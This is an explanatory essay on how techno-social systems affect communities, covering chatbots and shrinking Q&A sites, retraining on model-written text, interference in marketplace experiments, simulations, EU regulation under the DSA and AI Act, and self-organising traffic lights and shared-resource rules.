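When people ask a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a public website, the exchange is normally private, so others cannot find the answer later. Researchers have therefore tested whether chatbots reduce shared knowledge mainly by studying Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by 25 per cent relative to other websites within six months of ChatGPT's release. A later study put the average fall at 14 per cent. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found the decline mainly among newer users.

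The remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions about Python fell from 33 per cent of the total to 6.7 per cent three years after the release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics the site had already covered heavily, where language models had plenty of text to learn from. The mix of topics did not shift like this between 2019 and 2022, which supports the view that chatbots caused the change.

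These figures are shares, so they do not show that people now post more advanced questions. If the total number of questions fell by more than 72 per cent, the number of advanced questions fell too. A fall of that size is possible. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for developers working with the Ethereum blockchain, questions dropped from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026).

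The same study shows that chatbots cannot be the whole explanation, because experts were already leaving the Ethereum site before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The site's highest-ranked users wrote 53.5 per cent of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9 per cent in 2022.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, question earlier findings that people asked for help online less often after ChatGPT's release. They compared 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, where a chatbot is a poor substitute for other members. In the first six months after the release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. Detection software found too little AI-written text to hide declines of the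 size that earlier studies had reported.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because trends in different kinds of community had been diverging for years. For example, posts to communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking at that rate.

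Such drift makes the early estimates for Stack Overflow less certain, but it is too slow to explain the later losses. A site that shrinks by 18 per cent a year still has 55 per cent of its questions after three years, whereas the Ethereum site had about 10 per cent. Developers' interest in Ethereum may also have fallen, but chatbots seem the most likely main cause of the remaining decline. The contrast with Reddit makes sense if programmers want a correct answer, while many Reddit users also want to hear from somebody with the same problem.

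Evidence about Wikipedia is thinner. Han and colleagues list it among the sites where participation has declined, while Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that found only limited effects on contributions. A fall in visits would be even harder to interpret, because people who get a fact from a chatbot may still depend on a Wikipedia editor's work. But they would not see the page, so they would be unlikely to correct it.

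The claim that fewer questions will mean less knowledge is a forecast, and whether it proves right depends on which questions disappear. Losing yet another question about loops does little harm, because the answer is already public. Questions about new subjects matter more, and people still ask some of them on Stack Overflow. For example, questions about OpenAI's API rose from 0.008 to 0.150 per cent of the total.

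### When models train on text they have influenced

Later language models train partly on text that earlier ones wrote. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studied which features of the original data survive this retraining. He concluded that the stable signal survives, meaning the part of the data that the model does not influence. Unlike the 2020 theory of retraining, this result does not require the model's influence to be small.

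For language models, suppose a share *λ* of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest from people. A perfectly trained model reproduces its training data, so

new model = (1 − *λ*) × human text + *λ* × old model

Each round of training multiplies the model's distance from human text by *λ*, the share of the training text that the model wrote. Suppose people use "delve" 2 times in every 100 places where it would fit, and a model uses it 20 times. If the model wrote 90 per cent of the training text, its rate falls to 18.2 after one round, 8.3 after ten and 2.1 after fifty. A small share of human text is therefore enough to bring the model close to the human rate over many rounds, provided that each round includes a fresh supply.

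In practice, developers keep old data and add to it, which slows the recovery. If each round adds one part human text and nine parts model text to the pool, halving the remaining error eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. The model still approaches human usage in theory, but no company will retrain it that many times.

Hardt also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. With no human text, the model in his equations stays the same. Real models train on finite samples, and if a rare phrase is missing from the sample, the next model cannot learn it. Earlier research found that repeated training on generated text can make models lose such rare material, a failure known as model collapse.

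Evidence from podcasts makes it harder to defend the assumption that human text stays fixed. If people also move 5 per cent of the way towards the model's current usage in each round, then with the same starting figures, people and model both settle at 8 uses in 100. This is four times the original human rate, and later data contain no evidence that the rate was ever 2.

People may not drift so passively, since many seem to have dropped "delve" once they associated it with machines. But they can only avoid habits they notice, and participants in the dot experiment did not notice how far the biased algorithm had moved them. Yakura and colleagues worry that a few AI companies could gain a hidden influence over culture. Whether this happens depends on how much new text comes from models and how much people adopt the models' habits, which researchers have so far measured mainly for a few dozen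 words.

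## How can these effects be measured or foreseen, and who must do it?

To measure how a system affects the people around its users, a researcher has to compare a community that has the system with a similar one that does not. Counting how often podcasters say "delve" shows that speech has changed, but does not measure this effect. Companies rarely compare communities when they test their products. They usually run A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen users who get a new version with everyone else.

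Comparing users of a new version with users who keep the old one assumes that the new version does not affect the second group. In a techno-social system it often does, because both groups share roads, cars or conversations. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment in an experiment affects other people's outcomes.

### A discount that takes cars from other riders

*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a discount. Riders with the discount book more rides, which leaves fewer cars for riders without it.

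Suppose 200 people open the app in an hour, and 60 per cent of them would request a ride at the normal price and 90 per cent with the discount. Each car makes one trip an hour. The company gives the discount to 100 of the people at random, and if cars run short, every request has the same chance of getting one.

| Cars | Rides if nobody has the discount | Rides if everybody has it | True gain | Rides in the test (with discount / without) | Gain the test implies for all 200 |
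|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 / 40 | 40 |
| 150 | 120 | 150 | 30 | 90 / 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 120 | 180 | 60 | 90 / 60 | 60 |

With 100 cars, the discount only changes who gets a ride. Each group would have taken 50 rides without the test. During the test, the discounted riders take 60 and the others take 40, so the company sees a gap of 20 and concludes that the discount works. With 150 cars, nobody loses a ride during the test, so the company would find no harm even if it looked carefully at the riders without the discount. The cars run out only after the company gives everybody the discount.

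Bright and colleagues proved that the ordinary comparison overstates the effect in such markets if the change moves demand in the same direction for every type of customer. On social networks the comparison often understates the effect, because a test on individual readers misses changes in what people write for them.

### Randomising whole groups

In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) ran two simultaneous experiments on Airbnb to measure interference bias in a real market. Airbnb charged some hosts a higher fee. The researchers first sorted listings into groups of close competitors. In a random quarter of the groups, they assigned the fee separately to each listing. In the rest, every listing in a group got the same fee.

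When each listing was assigned its fee separately, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Assigning fees to whole groups of listings lowered that estimate by 19.76 per cent, to about 0.28, probably because guests who avoided a listing with the higher fee had been booking an untreated one nearby, which widened the gap. Hosts were probably not copying one another, since only 13.3 per cent had searched for specific dates in their own area over a month. Some guests must also have compared listings in different groups, so the true error was probably larger than a fifth. Earlier studies cited by Holtz and colleagues found effects overstated by up to 100 per cent, and *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) also reports that the bias can be as large as the effect itself.

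Group assignment works well only if the groups have many links inside them and few between them, as *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains. It also reduces precision, because bookings for listings in the same group tend to rise and fall together. By a standard formula, *n* listings in groups of *m* carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in bookings that lies between groups. With 10,000 listings in groups of 100 and *ρ* at 0.05, the experiment is only as informative as one with about 1,700 independent listings. On a platform like X, well-separated groups may not exist, because an influencer with a million readers has some in every group.

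### Switching a whole city on and off

A switchback experiment turns a change on and off for a whole city or market in alternating periods, so treated and untreated riders never compete for the same car at the same moment. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a company that compares fares of $2.00 and $2.20 a mile over 20,000 ride requests. It divides the requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and picks a fare at random for each block, so the experiment has only 20 independent assignments.

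Effects can also spill over from one block to the next. Drivers who went to a busy district for the higher fare are still there when the fare drops, and riders may wait for a lower fare if the company announces it in advance. Liu and Zhong call the first effect carryover and the second anticipation. The simplest remedy for carryover is to discard the start of each block, which removes a fifth of the data if the effects last for 200 requests.

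Longer carryover leaves much less usable data. If the effects lasted for 1,200 requests, researchers using Liu and Zhong's method would have to join neighbouring blocks in pairs and use only the pairs that happened to have the same fare throughout, about five out of ten. The two fares can be assigned to five pairs in 32 ways, so even an enormous effect could not produce a P value below 1 in 32, or about 0.03. Liu and Zhong also provide a test for how long carryover lasts, but it gives only a minimum duration.

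Switchbacks therefore suit systems whose effects fade within hours. They suit Airbnb less well, because guests may look at listings for weeks before they book, and Bright and colleagues note that an interface that kept switching would confuse its users. X's feed would be even harder to test this way, because people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed. Those accounts would still affect what people see during the chronological periods, so the experiment would understate the difference between the two feeds.

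### Correcting the arithmetic

Other methods keep individual assignment and correct the result afterwards. A ride-hailing company's software matches cars to riders, so it can also calculate a "shadow price", the value of one more request. Bright and colleagues multiply this value by the number of extra requests a discount would bring, which is 60 in the example. With 100 cars, every car is already busy, so the shadow price is zero and 60 × 0 gives the correct gain of zero. With 200 cars, each extra request produces one more ride, and 60 × 1 is again correct. Between these cases the shadow price changes as the cars run out, so the method is only approximate. It does not work where customers choose for themselves, as on Airbnb.

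*Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes a cruder correction for tests on drivers. If drivers are split evenly between the treated and untreated groups, and a rider has five treated and three untreated drivers nearby, the analysts double both numbers. A model then estimates the rider's chance of booking with ten drivers nearby and with six.

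A marketplace can also randomise both buyers and sellers, and show the new feature only when a treated buyer looks at a treated seller's offer. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves for a simplified market that the standard analysis of such a test overestimates small effects, while a new method underestimates them. If a real market resembled the model, a company could calculate both estimates and expect the true effect to lie between them. But many changes cannot be limited to particular pairs of buyers and sellers. Holtz and colleagues point out that a new pricing tool, for example, reaches the seller whoever the buyer is.

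### What outsiders can do with a browser extension

Only a platform can run most of these experiments. Outsiders can use a browser extension to change what people see without the platform's permission, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest for feed algorithms intended to benefit users and society, used this method on Facebook, X and Reddit in 2024. Its team described the difficulties in *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, written just after that year's US election.

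Recruitment was the worst problem. The team had budgeted $20 per participant, based on an earlier study that recruited through Facebook advertisements. During the election campaign, advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation, so the team paid about a dozen market research firms to find people. Of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey, roughly 300 qualified and expressed interest, 60 installed the extension, and 30 kept it installed and completed the first questionnaire. More than 250,000 people started the survey and about 7,000 became participants, at a total cost of $60 to $65 each.

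The team had planned for 15,000 participants and eight algorithms but tested five algorithms, three of them contest winners and two based on classifiers from Google Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online harms. The test started two months late. Until the day before the election, a software bug kept the survey emails from reaching two-thirds of users, but about 5,000 people, or 77 per cent, still answered. The project cost almost $1 million, including more than $400,000 for software.

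The smaller sample limits what the experiment can detect. If the team kept its planned double-sized control group, 5,000 answers come to about 700 for each algorithm and 1,400 for the control group. Comparing one algorithm with the control group, without using the earlier survey answers, would detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations four times out of five. That is slightly larger than the effect of X's feed on political opinions, which was 0.12.

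Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the result holds for these participants. But people who let strangers alter their feeds for months for a small payment are unusual, and others might react differently. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used a phone saw the platform's normal feed there.

The computer scientist Ceren Budak discussed further problems in a 2026 lecture, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, including choosing which outcomes to measure, building content filters and relying on toxicity scores, which are only software estimates. If an algorithm ranks posts by one toxicity score and researchers evaluate it with a similar one, it may do well without readers noticing any improvement, an example of Goodhart's law.

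### Simulating a society

An experiment can only test a system that already exists, so researchers often use agent-based models to foresee effects. In these models, each simulated person or vehicle follows simple rules and interacts with the others. SUMO, the traffic simulator used in the Italian and Salt Lake City studies, works this way.

The FuturICT project aimed to do this for society as a whole. *Towards a Living Earth Simulator* (Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues, 2013) sets out a plan for a collection of linked models. A "Planetary Nervous System" would supply data from phones, sensors and the web, and a public platform would let anyone explore the results. Users would ask what is happening now, what would happen if a policy changed, and what may come next. In one example, a simulated flu pandemic, giving antiviral drugs to 30 per cent of people with symptoms delays the epidemic by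 several weeks.

Paolucci and colleagues wrote that long-term forecasts "are simply not a goal" of their plan to model society. They compared society to a motorway so full that a lorry pulling out to overtake will sooner or later cause a jam. A model cannot predict which lorry will cause the jam, but it can show that the road has reached a dangerous state, and officials can act on that.

It is harder to show that such a model is right. Helbing had already set out the difficulties in *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*. He reported that a considerable share of sociologists thought mathematical models of society were bound to fail. He was more hopeful, but noted that there is only one human history to test a model against, and that a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit anything.

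In Helbing's best example, researchers used radar to measure how drivers follow the car in front, then fitted several rival models to the data. The models' errors were between 12 and 17 per cent, and mostly between 17 and 22 per cent on new data, so no model was clearly the best. If measurements can't identify the right model of one car following another, they are unlikely to identify the right model of an economy. Helbing recommended using several models side by side, even if they contradict one another. That is sensible, but models that agree may share a mistake.

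### Simulated people built from language models

Instead of writing the rules by hand, a researcher can give a language model a description of a person and ask what that person would do. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents this way in 2024 from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced their subjects' answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

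New situations seem harder to simulate. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with "digital twins", agents built from each person's earlier answers, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Dong and Yakura concluded in their 2026 study of metaphors that language models cannot simulate the diversity that makes groups of people creative.

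The lost variety matters more in a simulated society than in a survey. Suppose Merton's bank has 100 depositors, each of whom will withdraw once a certain number of others have. If these numbers run 0, 1, 2, up to 99, each withdrawal triggers the next and the bank fails. If a simulator gives every depositor the average number, about 50, nobody withdraws. Mark Granovetter, a sociologist who analysed crowds this way in 1978, pointed out that changing the 1 to a 2 stops the chain after one person. A model can therefore describe individuals almost perfectly and still be completely wrong about what the group does.

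Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed simulations that use language models to stand in for people in 2025, and found that many researchers had checked them only by judging whether the agents seemed believable. Language models learn from human writing, so they will nearly always seem believable. A better test is whether the simulation reproduces the result of a field experiment that the model could not have read about. The pricing experiments with language models avoid this problem because the model is itself the seller, not a stand-in for a person.

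### When people react to the forecast

Even a valid simulation can fail once officials publish its results. If people hear that antivirals will delay the epidemic, they may become less careful and bring the peak forward. Paolucci and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem and wanted simulations to include the public's reaction to the published results. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecast that allows for people's reaction can exist, but to make one, the forecaster has to know what the reaction will be.

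Forecasts are hard to check when they change public behaviour. If an epidemic turns out smaller than forecast, the model may have been wrong, or the warning may have led people to take precautions. A forecaster can seal some forecasts and open them after the event, which tests the model but not the effect of publishing a forecast. Publishing forecasts only in randomly chosen regions would measure that effect, but people travel and read one another's news, so the forecasts would also influence people in the other regions.

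### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used search terms to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. It was meant to be a week or two faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But by early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. In *Science* in 2014, David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Vespignani reported that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting the CDC's older figures forward would have been more accurate.

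The original model was part of the problem. Google had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. Lazer and colleagues also blamed changes to the search engine. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold might then search for flu treatments, and Flu Trends would count that as a sign of flu. Google made these changes to improve its search service, so the figures could become wrong without anyone manipulating the measure or even reacting to it.

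The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published the list of search terms it used. News coverage probably also led healthy people to search. The remedy would have been to recalibrate the model regularly against the CDC's figures, which did not depend on Google. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The Planetary Nervous System would have had the same problem with every platform that supplied its data.

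### Who must measure: the Digital Services Act

In the EU, the main duty lies with the platform. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

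| Article | What these companies must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of their service every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and users' mental well-being. |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include testing and adapting their algorithms. |
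| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explain their algorithms on request, give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, and give researchers access to public data. |

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the first two of these duties. Its complaint (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*) concerns a feedback loop it calls the "rabbit hole effect". The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that other large platforms with similar feeds have the same obligations.

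*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission considers its analysis and safeguards inadequate. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

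The European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll in February, and in July to features of Instagram and Facebook that include personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, concerns scam advertisements. The Commission believes that the risk from these advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Companies can reply to preliminary findings, and a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

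Under the duties to assess and mitigate, the company chooses how to measure its own effects. It could conclude from an A/B test that its feed does no harm, even though the test misses effects that spread between users. Article 40 gives outsiders some means of checking. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for non-public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for hindering researchers' access to public data. But the article does not let researchers change a feed, so they will still need browser extensions or the company's help to run experiments.

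Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users opt out of personalised ranking, but the company can keep its ranked feed as the default. The experiment on X also suggests that leaving the ranked feed does not undo its effects on long-term users. Some effects fall outside the law's scope. Google Maps counts as a very large platform, but Article 34 does not mention traffic, so a town like Leonia would struggle to rely on it.

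### Feedback loops in the AI Act

Of the two laws, only the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and must take measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits, and some police work, but not ordinary social media feeds.

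These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the act this year and postponed them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

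The wording of Article 15 also leaves room for argument. A bank that replaces its scoring model once a year could say that the model does not "continue to learn", although yearly retraining creates the same loop more slowly. The word "biased" is also hard to apply, because a bank whose interest rates push borrowers into default can still predict defaults exactly, as in the earlier example, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no bias. To find out how many would have defaulted at the basic rate, the bank would have to offer that rate to some borrowers at random, which Article 15 does not expressly require.

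## What design principles have been proposed for socially aware systems?

EU laws require companies to reduce the harm their systems do to communities, but mostly let companies choose the design. Physicists, computer scientists and philosophers had proposed designs well before those laws, under two overlapping names. Socially aware ICT is supposed to perceive social roles, meet social expectations and anticipate the effects of its actions on a community. Socio-inspired ICT runs on mechanisms borrowed from society, such as norms, trust and self-organisation.

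### From place to activity to social setting

Ferscha, Farrahi and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-Inspired ICT*, trace how systems came to use more information about the people around them. A context-aware system uses information about its situation, such as its location, as when a phone silences itself in a concert hall. An activity-aware system also uses what its owner is doing, such as sitting, walking or driving, which it can work out from motion sensors. A socially aware system adds information about who is nearby, how they know one another and how they have dealt with one another before. "Aware" means only that the software has such data and acts on them. Ferscha and colleagues concede that social awareness has no formally accepted definition.

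One of their examples is a man pushing hard through a crowd as he leaves a railway station. His phone can supply his location and body sensors can show that he is agitated, but neither shows whether he is late for work or caught in a mass panic. To distinguish the two, a system would also need data on his usual routine and on what the rest of the crowd is doing. The difference matters because showing one late commuter the quickest exit is useful, but sending a whole frightened crowd to the same exit could be deadly.

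By 2013 researchers had built many of the sensors. The "sociometer", a wearable device, measures how long people talk face to face, how close they are to others and how active they are. A phone application called VibeFone used location, proximity and tone of voice to infer parts of its user's social life, and one of its modes gave people feedback on how they were speaking. The tests were small, and some tried to predict attraction between people at speed-dating events. Ferscha and colleagues set out what a socially aware system would need in a position paper, but did not build one. Ferscha also worked on "socially aware" cars that take other drivers into account when they change lanes or avoid a hazard, but only in simulations.

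The obvious objection is surveillance, because a system that recognises social roles needs records of who spends time with whom, and few people would hand those over gladly. Consent is also harder to get than for location data, because a badge that records its wearer's conversations also records the people they talk to. FuturICT proposed to analyse data as they arrive, avoid storing large amounts of raw data and pass on mostly general conclusions. This reduces the risk of theft and later misuse, but a conclusion such as "this man has stopped seeing his friends" may be more sensitive than the locations behind it, so a system that needs less personal information is safer.

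### Roles, expectations and consequences

FuturICT proposes that socially aware ICT should recognise the social roles of the people it deals with, behave as they would expect, and anticipate the consequences of its actions. For a navigation service, recognising roles could mean distinguishing an ambulance from a commuter, and some services already plan routes for particular kinds of vehicle. Meeting expectations could mean keeping through traffic away from a school at half past eight, even where the law allows it. Anticipating consequences would mean calculating how traffic will flow on a road once everyone who gets the same advice has followed it. The simulations of Italian cities suggest that anticipating consequences matters most.

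FuturICT also proposes judging a product by its benefit to the community, whereas designers usually judge it by how well it serves its user. These standards can conflict. Informed drivers in the Braess network are always quicker than the rest, so a designer who considered only the app's users would tell all 4,000 drivers about the shortcut, which would slow everyone down. Minimising the average travel time across all drivers would mean telling only 500.

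That designer would still have to choose which 500 drivers get the shortcut, and with it trips over 20 minutes shorter than everyone else's. The app could rotate the shortcut so that each driver gets it one day in eight and everyone gains a little. But drivers would remember the road after their first trip and keep using it, so the scheme would fail within two weeks. The designer must also decide who belongs to the community. An average over drivers to the George Washington Bridge, for example, doesn't count Leonia's residents.

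A system that can predict how a community will react can also help its owner produce the reaction they want, as the town's false forecast did at the beach. FuturICT's main safeguard was a public platform where anyone could question its models and data. This would expose some manipulation, though few citizens have time to check a model of their own city. Limiting how far ahead a system can predict, and what it can act on, is a cruder safeguard but easier to enforce. The best-developed design in this literature happens to have both limits.

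### Traffic lights without a central plan

Most cities run their traffic lights on timetables that engineers calculate in advance for typical situations, such as the morning rush. The junctions repeat these timetables in a common cycle. Finding the best schedule for a whole network is NP-hard, so nobody can do it for a large city as the traffic changes. In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008), Lämmer and Helbing argue that the timetables suit an average situation that never quite occurs. A method that reached, say, 95 per cent of the best possible result for the traffic actually on the road would do better than the timetables.

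They took their method from pedestrians. When two crowds meet at a narrow passage, one side streams through for a while as pressure builds up on the other side, and then the direction changes, almost as if a traffic light controlled it. In Lämmer and Helbing's design, each junction calculates a similar pressure, or priority, for every stream of traffic and gives the green light to the highest:

priority = cars to serve / (penalty + setup time + green time needed)

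The setup time is the few seconds needed to clear the junction before a light can turn green. The penalty applies only to streams waiting at red, and accounts for the extra delay to the cars that would lose their green light. The result is roughly the number of cars per second the junction would serve if it chose that stream.

Suppose a side street has the green light and four cars still to clear. They need 8 seconds, so the street's priority is 4/8 = 0.5. Cars can leave the two-lane main road at one per second. The setup time and the penalty are 5 seconds each. The table gives the extra waiting in car-seconds, so ten cars that wait one second each count as 10.

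| Cars waiting on the main road | Main road's priority | Extra waiting if the side street finishes first | Extra waiting if the light switches now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 32 | 56 |
| 12 | 12/22 = 0.55 | 96 | 88 |

The light stays green for the side street when four cars are waiting on the main road and switches when there are twelve, which causes less waiting in both cases.

The count also includes cars still approaching that will reach the junction before the queue ahead of them clears. With twelve cars on the main road, this covers cars up to 17 seconds away, or about 240 metres at 50 km/h. When a group of cars comes within that range, the priority of its stream jumps, and the light can turn green in time for the group to pass without stopping. Neighbouring junctions can therefore produce a "green wave" that nobody planned. The junction has no information about who is in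 the cars or where they are going.

### When local control makes things worse

FuturICT concedes that a self-organising system need not reach a sustainable or optimal state. The priority rule, for example, worked well in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it cleared the side roads too slowly, and the queues spread to other junctions. Helbing told idw, a German science news service, that on its own the rule was "worse than traffic light controls already in place".

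The trouble comes from the links between junctions. Lämmer and Helbing describe a simple rule that is the best possible for either of two junctions alone. When the two are connected, queues grow without limit, although the roads have enough capacity for the traffic. Each light stays green for a street that has already emptied, while the cars that could have used the time are stuck at the other junction.

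Their remedy is a second rule that overrides the priorities. When too many cars are waiting in a stream, the stream joins a list, and the junction serves the list in order of arrival before it returns to the priorities. The number that counts as too many falls as time passes:

critical number = average arrivals in time *T* × (*T*max − *z*) / (*T*max − *T*)

Here *z* is the time since the stream's last green phase, including the green phase it is about to get. *T* is the interval at which each stream should normally get a turn, and *T*max is the longest interval allowed. If a side street receives four cars a minute, *T* is 90 seconds and *T*max is 150 seconds, the street needs six cars to join the list after 90 seconds, three after 120 and none after 150.

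The second rule also performs poorly on its own in heavy traffic, because it is not designed to save time. In the simulations, the two rules together made travel times shorter and more predictable. They can keep queues finite only if there is enough green time for all the streams. At a junction with four conflicting streams, setup times of 5 seconds and a *T* of 90 seconds, the streams together must need no more than 70 seconds of green in every 90.

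### From a simulated Dresden to a street in Lucerne

According to the Santa Fe Institute, the combined rules cut delays by 10 to 30 per cent in simulations. In *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (2008), Gershenson also simulated lights that follow simple local rules without communicating directly. These lights outperformed both fixed and adaptive methods.

Dresden's public transport company gave Lämmer a harder test, the district around the Mitte railway station. It was reputedly the most difficult part of the city to control, with seven bus and tram lines, and several engineering firms had already tuned its lights on a computer. In the same simulation, Lämmer's method more than halved the time buses and trams spent waiting at lights, according to TU Dresden's *Fußball statt Schach* (2009). Cars crossed the district 9 per cent faster, and pedestrians waited a third less. The university was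 reporting on its own researcher, who had applied for a patent with his doctoral supervisor, but the company's head of planning also expected a noticeable improvement.

The Swiss city of Lucerne has tested a similar idea at two junctions on a road that carries 18,000 vehicles and about 700 buses a day. A Swiss engineering firm developed the control system, which recalculates every second which stream of traffic should get a green light. Stadt Luzern's *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (2020), the city's report on the trial, does not mention Lämmer or Helbing. Researchers at ETH Zurich compared a week under the old system with a week under the new one.

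| Average wait in seconds | Kellerstrasse junction, old to new | Werkhofstrasse junction, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 31 to 22 | 35 to 34 |
| Buses | 4 to 3 | 12 to 6 |
| Cars | 35 to 29 | 37 to 23 |

Pedestrian waits of more than 90 seconds became 96 per cent less common at one junction and 85 per cent less common at the other. The city kept the new control and began looking for other places to use it.

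The trial compared only two weeks. *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung* (Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas, 2020) dates the switch between them to the late evening of 19 January 2020, while the city's summary has the weeks in the opposite order. With two periods, a randomisation test like those for switchback experiments could never give a P value below 0.5. But ordinary variation between two January weeks would hardly remove nearly all the long waits, so the improvement at these junctions is probably real. The averages don't show whether cars queued at the next junctions along the road instead.

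Lämmer and Helbing's 2008 theory models how traffic lights and cars affect each other, but it also assumes that drivers keep to their routes, so it leaves out how the lights affect people's decisions. If a junction becomes quicker, navigation services will measure the shorter delay and send more drivers through it, which could cancel some of the gain.

### Rules for sharing a battery

Local rules can also govern how people use a shared resource. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. She identified eight principles that these long-lasting arrangements tended to share. In 2012 Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and colleagues translated six of them into formal logic that software can run, creating what they call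 an electronic institution.

Suppose ten households share a battery that holds 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for the evening. If each uses the 5 kWh it would like, the battery runs out early. The table applies Ostrom's principles to the battery. Pitt and colleagues formalised the principles in the first six rows.

| Ostrom's principle | In the battery's software |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Only the ten registered meters can draw power. |
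| Rules that suit local conditions | Shares shrink after a cloudy day. |
| Users can change the rules | Households vote on whether to share equally, by need or by contribution. |
| Monitoring | Members can see how much each household took. |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning comes first, then the loss of one evening's share, then of three. |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A household can appeal to a panel of neighbours. |
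| Outside authorities respect the arrangement | This depends on the grid company and the law. |
| Small groups nested in larger ones | The street's battery belongs to a neighbourhood scheme with its own rules. |

With equal shares, each household gets 3 kWh, so one that takes 5 gains 2. If monitoring catches one breach in four and the penalty is the next evening's share, a cheat loses only 0.75 kWh on average, less than it gains. Losing three evenings' shares raises the average loss to 2.25 kWh, which is enough to make cheating a net loss. The sanctions start with a warning because some breaches are accidental, such as those caused by a faulty meter, and strict punishment from the start would drive out honest members.

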